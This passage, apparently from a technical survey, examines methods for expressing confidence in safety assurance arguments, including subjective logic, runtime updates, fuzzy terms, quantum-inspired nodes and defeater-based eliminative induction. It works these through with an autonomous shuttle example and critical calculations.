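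Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a similar distinction without numbers. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, they mark the conclusion "uncertain" even when the subclaims are false.

### Keep the assumption or average it out

The top claim in the table still depends on an assumption, and the 2026 paper offers two ways to handle it. The conditional treatment labels the claim "G1 given A1" and passes the condition to every claim above. If those claims have assumptions of their own, the conditions accumulate. The unconditional treatment uses deduction to average over the assumption being true and false. It then marks the assumption as consumed, so nobody applies it again further up.

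Suppose the shuttle's argument assumes that the operator keeps it in the depot outside daylight. If so, the assessor is 95% confident that it stays within its limit in all the lighting it meets. If the operator sometimes sends it out in low sun, confidence is only 20%. The assessor is 90% confident in the assumption. To keep the calculation short, it uses single probabilities:

```
conditional:      95% if the operator keeps to the rule, 20% if not
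averaged out:     0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%
averaged twice:   0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 80.8%
```

The "consumed" mark prevents the error in the third line, but it doesn't solve the problem of two branches that share an assumption. Suppose confidence that the shuttle stops in time is 98% if the operator keeps to the rule and 50% if not, or 93.2% on average. Multiplying that average by the other claim's average gives 82% for both claims together. Multiplying the two claims' confidences within each case and then averaging the results gives 85%. In a large argument, the assessor should therefore average out an assumption only where all the branches that depend on it meet.

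In a report about several states, the conditional treatment keeps the dangerous case visible. An operator who reads "95% if, 20% if not" knows that the depot rule matters, which the average of 87.5% doesn't show. However, comparing the total risk with a limit requires an average.

The paper also varies the opinion on the assumption to see how the top claim changes. One case is labelled "full uncertainty" but has a disbelief of 1, meaning the assumption is certainly false. If the top claim is false whenever the assumption is, its expected probability is zero. With actual full uncertainty and base rates of 0.5, that probability would be about 42%. Subjective logic should prevent this confusion of uncertainty with disbelief, but the notation doesn't do so automatically.

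The base rate can also hide ignorance. In their 2024 paper, Herd and colleagues consider software that recognised 500 construction signs and missed 10. The argument assumes that the camera works properly, and this assumption has an expected probability of 91%. They have no information on what would happen if it didn't, so they give that case full uncertainty. The published expected probability for the top claim is still 98%, the same as with a perfect camera. Only the lower end of the 95% interval, at 89.6%, reflects this ignorance.

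If the unknown case is assigned a probability of 0.5, the result should be 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 94%, by the law of total probability. The published opinion has a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.092, so reaching 98% requires a base rate of about 0.98. Nearly all the ignorance therefore counts in the system's favour. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower end of the interval would be about 80%. Reviewers should ask for the base rate of every important opinion, which tables of results often omit.

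The 2026 paper names two further limits. Multiplication and cumulative fusion assume independent evidence, but several measurements often come from the same dataset or AI model. People must also supply the conditional opinions, and larger arguments need more of them. The paper suggests using counts where they exist and calibrated verbal judgements elsewhere. Another method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, needs four values for each claim or item of evidence at the bottom of the argument. An argument with 110 items of evidence, the average in the published arguments mentioned earlier, would need 440 values, and its steps would still have to be justified.

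### Updating opinions on the road

UL 4600 introduced safety performance indicators, each of which is tied to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. Crossing the threshold is a sign that the claim is false. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses leading indicators to update opinions during operation. Its example is software that detects traffic cones at highway construction sites. The update has four steps:

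1. A monitor examines ten camera frames. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. The monitor turns the counts into an opinion. Ten good frames give (0.83, 0, 0.17), and nine good frames with one violation give (0.75, 0.08, 0.17).
3. Cumulative fusion adds this opinion to the existing opinion on the claim.
4. If there were violations, a further operator immediately moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

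Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an opinion of (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). The paper adds some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset. Here too, the counts describe individual detections, not whether the detector meets a requirement. The opinion would be the same whether the requirement were to find 95% of cones or 97%, but confidence that the detector meets it would be about 93% in the first case and close to zero in the second.

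Without the extra uncertainty, an ordinary Bayesian update would barely change the belief of 95.6% after one violation in ten frames. If the penalty removes a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the indicator, which is 8.3%, belief falls to 87.6% and takes about 440 windows without a violation to recover. Recovery is faster if the original opinion is less certain, because new evidence counts for more.

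The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others, belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. Uncertainty turned into disbelief during a run with repeated violations and into belief during a run without any. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time run. The rule behaved as its designers intended, but the tests don't show whether it would warn an operator in time to prevent an accident.

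The penalty's quick reaction can lower belief sharply even when the detector has got no worse. If every window contained one violation, a Bayesian update would still give a belief of 95% after 20 windows, but the penalty would reduce it to 19%. One violation removes 8.3% of the belief in a window of ten frames but only 1% in a window of 100. The effect of a violation also fades as good windows follow, so a recent violation lowers the final belief more than an early one. The resulting belief works as an alarm level, but not as a probability for calculating the expected number of missed pedestrians.

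The monitor would be harder to build for a real road. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a vehicle usually has no way to detect that it missed one, so the shuttle would need a second sensor or people to check recordings. The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence in cone detection. The method assumes that windows are independent, although the same glare can last for many windows in a row. The paper leaves this correlation to future work and says that the thresholds may need extensive tuning.

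### Words for degrees of confidence

Diemert and Weber (2025) address the difficulty of choosing numbers with Certus, a small programming language in which assessors describe their confidence with terms such as "very low", "med" or "high". Each term is a fuzzy set, so a value can belong to it partly. In their illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fully count as "high", and values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly.

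Assessors also write the rules that determine confidence in a claim from confidence in the claims that support it. For the shuttle, a rule might be: "If confidence in braking is at least high, use the confidence in detection. Otherwise use the lower of the two." A reviewer can read and challenge this rule without knowing probability theory. Certus also has a ready-made rule called FUSE, which scores the terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages them and rounds down. It would combine "certain" for daylight with "zero" for low sun into "med", so it is a poor choice for a claim that must hold in every state.

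Defeaters count negatively in FUSE, and Certus is designed to check every rule against 12 principles for handling defeaters. Diemert and Weber tried a prototype of Certus on part of a safety argument for adaptive cruise control, and the result roughly matched that of an earlier Bayesian network. They say studies are still needed to find out whether people can use Certus and whether its results are trustworthy.

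Certus makes vague judgements easier to express, but it doesn't represent ignorance separately from disbelief. The bottom of its scale means "no confidence that the claim is true", which fits both a claim that tests have refuted and one that nobody has tested. The defeaters in the diagram may show which is the case, but the final term doesn't. Assessors could define "unknown" as their own fuzzy set that includes every value from 0 to 1 equally. However, the "greater than" and "less than" operators reduce each set to a single number, which for "unknown" would be 0.5, the same as for a set centred on 0.5. Assessors would have to write a separate rule to check for "unknown" before any such comparison.

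## Does a quantum-inspired notation add anything?

The methods so far mostly attach numbers or words to the claims in an ordinary GSN diagram. Mjeda and Botterweck (2020), in *Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems*, instead propose new kinds of node that use ideas from quantum physics. Self-driving vehicles have to make decisions in unpredictable situations, so Mjeda and Botterweck want safety arguments to cover several possible states of the vehicle and its surroundings. They suggest that software engineers could borrow from quantum theory, which has uncertainty built in and which physicists have used for decades. They argue for the idea in a ten-page position paper but do not test it.

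### A town of small robots

The example is Duckietown, a teaching project that began at MIT, in which small robots drive toy ducks around a model town. Each robot's only sensor is a camera. The robots have to follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid duck pedestrians, although the lighting varies and the software sometimes detects road markings that aren't there.

Mjeda and Botterweck add three fields to GSN nodes:

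```
nodeType     classic | superposition | entangled
belief       a decimal number, such as 0.9
promptType   mandatory | highly recommended | example | recommended
```

A classic node is an ordinary GSN node. A superposition node stands for several possibilities, and the degrees of belief assigned to the entangled nodes that come out of it must add up to one. The prompt types come from a 2019 draft of UL 4600, which lists prompts for authors to consider, such as what happens on black ice. Authors must consider the mandatory prompts, need a good reason to skip a highly recommended one, and may ignore the rest.

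In outline, the example argument looks like this:

```
Goal: The robots will not hit any type of duck
    Goal [mandatory]: The robots stop for the ducks they detect,
                      or avoid them
    Goal [mandatory, superposition]: Identify and mitigate the risks
                      from ducks that are hard to detect
        Goal [entangled, 0.9]: The mitigations are complete
                      and sufficient
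        Goal [entangled, 0.1]: The response to faults includes
                      feedback to the accident log
```

The diagram also assumes that the camera works and that the lighting is acceptable. The lighting assumption is almost word for word the shuttle's A1. So even the example that introduces the notation assumes a single lighting state.

### A photon and a mixed beam

A quantum system with two basic states, called a qubit, can be in a superposition of both:

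```
|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩      where |α|² + |β|² = 1
```

The numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Mjeda and Botterweck link beliefs to these squared amplitudes, so beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 would correspond to amplitudes of √0.9 and √0.1.

A photon's polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates, is a real example of a qubit. If 0 means horizontal and 1 means vertical, a photon with amplitudes √0.9 and √0.1 vibrates at about 18 degrees to the horizontal, and a horizontal filter lets it through with probability 0.9. The filter would also let through 90% of the photons from a lamp that emits horizontal photons 90% of the time and vertical ones 10% of the time. But the lamp's output is an ordinary mixture, in which every photon is either horizontal or vertical and we don't know which.

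Turning the filter to 45 degrees reveals the difference:

```
superposition:   (√0.9 + √0.1)² / 2      = 0.8
mixture:         0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5   = 0.5
```

Physicists call this a measurement in the Hadamard basis. If β were negative, the superposition would give 0.2 instead of 0.8, but the horizontal filter would still let through 90%. A superposition therefore contains information that the beliefs 0.9 and 0.1 leave out.

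A superposition would be useful in a safety argument only if something in the argument acted like the tilted filter, and Mjeda and Botterweck don't name anything that does. The shuttle's light meter, clock and camera all give evidence about which lighting state holds. Averaging over the states correctly predicts how often the low-contrast alarm fires. If the lighting were in a superposition, the alarm rate could differ from that average, and describing three lighting states would require two more numbers, called phases, which the engineers have no way to measure. The lighting at a crossing is in a definite state even when the shuttle can't tell which, so a mixture describes it correctly.

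Mjeda and Botterweck also expect notations of this kind to benefit from quantum computers, which could store the amplitudes directly. But reading a qubit returns only 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. Estimating the 0.9 to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 3,500 identically prepared qubits, whereas an ordinary computer stores the number in a few bytes.

### Entanglement and ordinary dependence

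Mjeda and Botterweck explain entanglement using two electrons that collide and then move in exactly opposite directions. They suggest that a vehicle's actions link its uncertainties to those of its surroundings in a similar way, at least until the next time step.

Opposite directions alone don't require quantum theory. If someone tears a playing card in half and posts the halves to two people, each can work out what the other received. Entanglement can produce stronger correlations than this, but they appear only when experimenters can choose between different measurements on each particle. In one game, two players who can't communicate each answer a random question. With any plan agreed in advance they win at most 75% of the time on average, but with entangled particles they can win about 85%.

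Nothing in the shuttle's argument involves such a choice of measurements. A joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of outcomes, is enough to describe how its uncertainties depend on each other. For the low-contrast alarm and low sun, the earlier figures give:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Other lighting | 0.039 | 0.911 |

If alarms and low sun were independent, the chance of both occurring together would be 0.079 × 0.05, or about 0.004, a tenth of the figure in the table. The table fully describes how they are related in a given minute. A joint distribution can just as well describe two cameras that fail together because they face the same sun.

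### Two goals that can both be true

A more basic problem is that the beliefs in the Duckietown example have to add up to one, which is right only if exactly one of the possibilities is true. The mitigations can be sufficient and the response to faults can also include feedback to the accident log, and a competent team would aim for both. If the team sets up the feedback and confirms that it works, belief in that goal should rise to nearly one. Under the sum rule, belief that the mitigations are sufficient would then have to fall to nearly zero.

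Mjeda and Botterweck don't say how to calculate belief in the goal above, and the possible readings give wildly different results:

| Reading of the two goals | Belief in the goal above |
|---|---|
| Both needed, exactly one is true | 0 |
| Both needed, independent | 0.09 |
| Either enough, independent | 0.91 |
| Either enough, exactly one is true | 1 |

If the argument needs both goals and exactly one is true, it can never succeed.

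The example would make sense with different goals. There could be a 0.9 chance that the mitigations are sufficient, and a 0.1 chance that they are not and the robot must rely on an emergency response. These cases are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. If the emergency response worked half the time, the chance of avoiding a collision would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. Feedback to an accident log can't replace the emergency response in this calculation, since it may prevent a later accident but not the current one.

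### Quantum models of judgement

Quantum mathematics is more useful for describing how people make judgements. Psychologists and economists have used it to model choices that are hard to explain with ordinary probability, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer.

Aerts, Sozzo and Tapia (2012), in *A Quantum Model for the Ellsberg and Machina Paradoxes*, apply it to a famous puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are yellow or black in unknown proportion. A person can bet on the colour of one ball:

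| Bet | Pays $12 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | Yellow or black | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they only want the better chance of winning, the first choice implies that the chance of black is below 1/3, while the second implies it is above 1/3. No single probability fits both choices, but in each case people avoid the bet with unknown odds.

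Aerts and colleagues represent the person's state of mind as a superposition of two urns, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. If w is the squared amplitude of the urn with no yellow balls, bet 2 is worth 8w dollars, compared with $4 for bet 1, and bet 3 is worth 12 − 8w dollars, compared with $8 for bet 4. The usual choices require w to be below 1/2 for the first pair of bets and above 1/2 for the second, so the model uses a different superposition for each pair.

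This fits the choices, but ordinary probabilities that change with the bet would fit them equally well. The worst-case reasoning of imprecise probability would too. Bet 2 might have no chance of winning and bet 3 only a 1/3 chance, so a cautious person picks bets 1 and 4. Ellsberg's puzzle shows that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, but explaining it doesn't require quantum mathematics. Aerts and colleagues make a stronger claim about a related puzzle by Mark Machina, which they say their model can represent and the main non-quantum alternatives can't.

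The mathematics is more clearly useful when the order of questions affects the answers. In a quantum model, answering a question changes the person's state, much as passing through a filter changes a photon's polarisation. Suppose we model a safety reviewer with the photon state above. The horizontal filter stands for "Is the track test convincing?" and the 45-degree filter for "Is the simulation convincing?"

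| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the track test | 90% | 50% |
| "Yes" to the simulation | 80% | 50% |

An ordinary model can reproduce these figures by giving each order its own probabilities. But the quantum model also predicts that the share of reviewers who answer both questions the same way, with two yeses or two noes, is identical in both orders. Here it is 50%. The shares must match for any starting state and any pair of questions in this kind of model, so a survey could prove the model wrong.

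Checking whether the order of questions changes the answers is also a simple test of whether quantum mathematics might help. If reviewers judge an argument differently depending on which branch they read first, a quantum model of their judgement may be worth trying. But the shuttle can read its clock and light meter in either order without changing the sun's position, so this test gives no reason to use a quantum model for the shuttle's uncertainty about the sun.

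### Showing alternatives and links without the physics

Mjeda and Botterweck are right about two weaknesses of ordinary GSN diagrams. Alternatives tend to disappear into assumptions, and a tree doesn't show when distant branches depend on the same thing. Presence conditions can make the alternatives visible, but they don't include probabilities. With plain labels, the shuttle's argument could show both the alternatives and the links:

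```
G2  Goal: The shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians
    Alternatives: lighting (exactly one applies to each encounter)
        Daylight   70%   G4  It misses 1 in 10,000
        Night      25%   G5  It misses 1 in 1,000
        Low sun     5%   G6  It misses 1 in 100
    Rule: average the miss rates, weighted by these shares
    Linked to G3: in low sun the shuttle may detect people later,
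                  which leaves less distance for braking
```

This version specifies that exactly one alternative applies, so the shares must add up to 100%. It also includes the rule for combining the miss rates and a reason for the link that a reviewer can question. The label "entangled" provides none of this. Nobody seems to have built or evaluated a tool for the quantum-inspired nodes since the paper appeared.

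Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use ordinary labels to find evidence that may be unreliable. A real problem prompted their work. After a team had issued a safety case, someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, but the tree didn't connect those tests. Hobbs and colleagues therefore label each item of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when, and which equipment the testers used. A program searches these labels for suspicious patterns, lowers confidence in all the evidence affected, and recalculates confidence in the top claim.

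Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an argument for a train control system with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged that one person had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. The same person had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%. This shows how much of the argument depends on one person, not that the approver was careless. They found it tedious to enter the labels by hand and expect real projects to take them from existing records. The labels reveal only the links that someone has thought to record, so a shared supplier would stay hidden if the labels didn't include suppliers.

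### When uncertainties interact

Research on systems that adjust themselves during operation has examined linked uncertainties in more detail, mostly with ordinary probability. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software controls physical processes. The main remedies it found were monitoring during operation, robust and adaptive control, and probabilistic reasoning.

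Cámara, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Software-intensive Systems*, modelled a news website that takes action, for example by starting extra servers, when its response time reaches a limit. The website measures the response time imperfectly, and its software then rounds the measurement to a coarse scale. They used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the total error over 20 time steps:

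| Source of error | Total error |
|---|---|
| Rounding only | 217 |
| Measurement only | 380 |
| Both | 584 |

The combined error is slightly less than 597, the sum of the separate errors, so on average the two sources don't make each other worse. But together they can cause a wrong decision that neither would cause alone. The model has a limit of 40 milliseconds and rounds to the nearest multiple of 30. Suppose the true response time is 46 and the website measures 43. Measurement error alone would give 43 and rounding alone would give 60, both over the limit. Together they give 30, so the website does nothing. An engineer who tested each source of error separately would not find this failure.

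Timing can cause similar problems. *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Troya and colleagues) describes a case in which a measurement error delays the decision to start another server, which then takes an unpredictable time to start. The combined error again differs from the sum of the two separate effects.

*Uncertainty Flow Diagrams* (Cámara, Hahner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a notation for such cases. It labels every input and output of a calculation with the kind and size of its uncertainty, so engineers can see where two kinds meet. In the worked example, the true value is 3.55 and the limit is 3.33. A sensor with an error of about 0.1 reads 3.45, which the software rounds to 3, so the value appears to be below the limit. The proposed formula accounts for both the sensor error and the rounding error, and gives a 69% probability that the value is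 over the limit.

That corrects the example, but the formula doesn't work in general. For a reading of 3.1, it gives a probability of almost 100% that the value is over 3.33, when the correct probability, given the sensor's error, is only about 1%. Even in the original example, comparing the reading with the limit *before* rounding gives a more accurate answer, 88.5%. The diagram still helps the engineer see where the rounding takes place, but the notation doesn't ensure that the uncertainties are combined correctly.

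Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, sort interactions into four categories, which also suit the shuttle:

- Independence: the time of sunset has no effect on whether a brake sensor fails.
- Dominance: if mud covers the lens, uncertainty about the sun hardly matters.
- Augmentation: a slightly dirty lens scatters low sunlight, so each makes the other worse.
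- Conflict: the two uncertainties pull in opposite directions, as when an extra camera makes detection more certain but the battery's range less certain.

The paper uses the categories to choose remedies for systems built on generative AI. For example, it argues that for AI agents that manage cloud computers, outdated memory dominates the limit on how much text a model can process at once, because processing more text doesn't help if the information is wrong. It assigns the categories by reasoning about three illustrative cases and doesn't measure the effects.

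The shuttle's engineers can use a category to decide what to look for, but not to work out how large the effect is. Suppose the shuttle misses 10 in 1,000 pedestrians in low sun with a clean lens, and 1 in 1,000 at night with a dirty lens. In low sun with a dirty lens, it might miss 11 in 1,000 or 40 in 1,000. The label "augmentation" fits any figure worse than the separate effects would suggest, so the engineers would have to test the two conditions together to find the rate.

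## Can doubts be recorded without numbers?

An engineer who suspects that a dirty lens makes low sun more dangerous can record that doubt before anyone measures the effect. Some methods base the whole assessment on such doubts. Assessors name each reason to doubt the argument, and then someone either removes it or openly accepts it.

The shuttle's assumption A1, "lighting is acceptable", lets the argument go through. An assessor could instead attach "the shuttle will meet unacceptable lighting" to the argument as a defeater, which keeps the claim above it open until somebody deals with the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same choice for a system that can withstand two faults. The developers can assume that a third fault will never occur, or they can record "more than two faults" as an unresolved defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it acknowledges the concern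 more explicitly.

### Claim, evidence or inference

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a Software Engineering Institute report, sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Suppose the shuttle's engineers cite a night test report to support the claim that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at night.

| Defeater | Attacks | Example | If the example is true |
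|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | "In service, the shuttle missed 40 of 10,000 pedestrians at night" | The claim is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | "The testers used an older version of the software" | The report gives no support, but the claim may still be true |
| Undercutting | The inference | "The night tests used dry roads only" | The report is accurate, but the claim doesn't follow from it |

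Each type of defeater needs a different response. The engineers can answer the undermining defeater by repeating the tests with the current software, and the undercutting one by testing on wet roads. If they can't eliminate a defeater, Goodenough and colleagues say they must either fix the system or narrow the claim. Here, narrowing the claim would mean adding "on dry roads" to it and keeping the shuttle off wet roads at night.

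### Why 15 out of 29 is not a probability

This approach is based on eliminative induction, which Francis Bacon proposed in 1620. Confidence in a claim grows as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, and favourable examples increase confidence only if they eliminate such a reason. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen calls i/n the "Baconian probability" of a claim, where n is the number of reasons for doubt people have identified and i is the number they have eliminated.

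Goodenough and colleagues consider a program with four blocks of code and ask whether any block contains an error so gross that running the block always exposes it. They start with one doubt per block and count how many they have eliminated. Before testing, the count is 0 out of 4, which does not mean that the program has such an error. One successful test runs three of the blocks and raises the count to 3 out of 4. They then add a doubt about the inference, which they eliminate, and three doubts about the test, such as whether its results belong to the current version. Those three stay open, so the final count is 4 out of 8.

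Ordinary probability describes the same test very differently. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before the test and 99.9% likely afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues find the count more insightful because it reflects what the test achieved. But the count leaves out how rare these errors were to begin with, so it starts at zero even for a program that is almost certainly free of them.

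Software can make the count look even more like a probability. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a tool that labels each goal with the number of defeaters ruled out and the total. The top goal in its example has the label 15/29. As a fraction, that is 52%, but the claim doesn't have a 52% chance of being true. The 14 open doubts might all be trivial, or one of them might be fatal. The percentage also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with safety:

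| Change to the original list | Count | As a percentage | Open doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 29 | 52% | 14 |
| Someone adds a new doubt | 15 of 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Someone adds a new doubt and eliminates it | 16 of 30 | 53% | 14 |
| Someone splits an eliminated doubt into five | 19 of 33 | 58% | 14 |
| Someone adds 29 easy doubts and eliminates them all | 44 of 58 | 76% | 14 |

The system is the same in every row, but raising a real new problem lowers the percentage and padding the list raises it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor documentation lets people game audits in this way and project false confidence. The list of open doubts is a better guide than the percentage, because padding doesn't shorten it.

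Goodenough and colleagues say the count shouldn't be reduced like a fraction, because 2 out of 4 leaves two doubts open and 1 out of 2 leaves only one. They also warn against comparing counts from different arguments. For example, if they divide their program into its two possible paths instead of its four blocks, the same test gives 1 out of 2 instead of 3 out of 4. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) writes the count as x|y, which looks less like a fraction.

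The fortiss tool also converts its counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A longer list of defeaters lowers the uncertainty, and eliminating defeaters raises belief and lowers disbelief. If the conversion worked like the formula for observations in subjective logic, a list of 98 uninvestigated doubts would give a disbelief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Goodenough and colleagues treat an open doubt as missing information, so it belongs under uncertainty.

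BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, after years of using GSN and Bayesian belief networks. The company says the method is still not quantitative but appears to make the case "more honest", and that it lets people doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. This is the company's opinion of its own work. The auditors had accepted its earlier cases too, so passing another audit wouldn't show that the new method is better.

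### A separate argument for confidence

Doubts and their answers can quickly overcrowd a diagram. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting the safety case into two linked arguments: a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

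Small black squares called assurance claim points connect the two. Each sits on a link in the safety argument and points to the part of the confidence argument that justifies it. In the shuttle's original diagram, they could go in three places:

- On the inference from G2 and G3 to G1: why are detecting pedestrians and stopping for them enough to make the shuttle acceptably safe?
- On the link to the context C1: is "no more than 1 in 1,000" the right definition of acceptable?
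- On the link to the test report Sn1: is this type of test suitable, and did the testers follow the procedure?

At each point, the confidence argument has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why these gaps are no cause for concern. Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps assurance deficits. They keep the reasoning qualitative because, except with purely statistical evidence, people must understand the sources of uncertainty before they can quantify them. They leave others free to add numbers if they find them useful.

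The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to GSN in 2021, along with a notation for challenges. Keeping the confidence argument separate makes the safety argument easier to read but doesn't reduce the work. The program example from Goodenough and colleagues has two claims and one test, but the confidence argument for one of its steps contains 13 claims.

### When can the assessors stop?

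Eliminative induction doesn't specify when a list of doubts is good enough, but the Assurance 2.0 method sets a demanding standard. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), its manifesto, calls for a systematic search for defeaters and an explanation in ordinary language of why the system has the properties claimed for it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how to judge the result, using logic before any formulas.

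The argument must first be sound. Software can check its structure, for example that every branch ends in evidence, an explicit assumption or an accepted doubt. People have to judge whether the evidence is good and whether each claim must be true if the claims beneath it are. For the shuttle's lighting, that inference requires a side claim that daylight, night and low sun cover every condition on the route.

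The case must also be indefeasible, meaning that the developers have considered and countered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as the developers know about them and have good reason to think these doubts don't affect the decision.

Developers and assessors work towards this by challenging the argument. Suppose an assessor attaches the doubt "the night tests used dry roads only" to the step that relies on the night test report. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool immediately marks the claim about night as "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to G1, even though nobody has examined the doubt yet. The claim about night doesn't become "false", even if the engineers confirm that every road was dry, because the shuttle may work well in the wet.

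The engineers can now refute the defeater, perhaps by finding a second series of night tests on wet roads. If the doubt is justified, they have to change the argument, change the shuttle, or accept the problem as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping refuted defeaters on record so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

### The doubt nobody wrote down

If the assessor had never asked about dry roads, the engineers could have eliminated every other doubt, reached a perfect count and declared the case indefeasible, even though the shuttle failed to detect 1 in 50 pedestrians when headlights reflected off a wet street. In this approach, an unlisted state is a defeater that nobody wrote down. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters will ever be complete, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard.

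Indefeasibility is therefore a judgement about what is missing from the case, so nobody can confirm it by reading the case alone. Bloomfield and Rushby single out one type of omission, "unknown knowns", a term from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek for assumptions people make without noticing. For example, the testers knew the roads were dry but never thought to mention it.

A claim point can at least mark where in an argument to look for doubts. According to *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, an argument that covers all hazards needs a confidence argument to support the belief that the developers have identified them all. Checklists can prompt further doubts. Argumentation theorists have drawn up standard questions for common types of argument, such as "how credible is E as an expert source?" for an appeal to an expert. For an argument that divides the world into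 lighting states, a useful question would be "what else varied in service but stayed the same in the tests?" That question might have revealed that the tests were all run on dry roads. But a checklist mostly covers problems that someone has met before.

People from outside the project may notice different things. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when AI developers assess their own systems, and recommend external "safety-case red-teamers" tasked with finding flaws in the reasoning. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) held workshops to identify defeaters, and *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to examine whether language models can help identify them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools, and lists confirmation bias and after-the-fact paperwork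 among the main weaknesses.

Comparing two lists of doubts gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose the developers find 20 doubts and outsiders, working separately, find 15, with 10 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the developers' doubts, so their 15 are probably about half of all the doubts, which would make 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to overlook the same things.

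### Which doubts matter?

A list of doubts gives "the night tests used dry roads only" the same weight as "page 12 of the test report has no date". Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, but leave the weighting to later work. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that eliminating a defeater increases confidence by an undefined amount.

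Assurance 2.0 addresses this objection by having developers assess the risk of every doubt they want to leave open. They consider how likely they are to be wrong in accepting the doubt and what the worst consequences would be. A "significant" doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so they have to eliminate or mitigate it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together may exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that 10 might be acceptable, "but not 100". "Negligible" doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

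The shuttle's figures fit this scheme well. The shuttle misses 82 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters and is allowed to miss up to 100, so the doubts the engineers accept can add at most 18 misses.

| Doubts left open | Possible extra misses | Possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 small doubts, each worth 1 miss | 10 | 92 |
| 100 small doubts, each worth 1 miss | 100 | 182 |
| Low sun makes up 7% of encounters instead of 5% | 20 | 102 |
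| A fifth of night encounters are on wet roads, where the shuttle misses 1 in 50 | 95 | 177 |

The doubts about low sun and wet roads are both significant, since either could push the shuttle over its limit. But multiplying a doubt's consequence by its likelihood can make it look minor. If the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the shuttle performs this badly on wet roads, the expected number of extra misses falls from 95 to 9.5, which fits within the margin. There is still a 10% chance that the shuttle falls far short of its requirement, so the engineers should report the likelihood and the consequence separately.

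The reply therefore requires numbers again, but only for the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby currently rely on "best-efforts expert review" and say that exact figures may not be necessary, because experts only need to know that a risk is well below the threshold. That works for an undated page, but the experts would have to do the calculation for the share of low sun, where a difference of two percentage points determines whether the shuttle passes.

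The weight of each doubt should also go on record, because assessments of soundness ignore doubts that the developers have accepted. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. A card for the shuttle might contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The night tests used dry roads only |
| Who raised it? | An outside assessor with experience of camera testing |
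| When? | During review of software version 3.2 |
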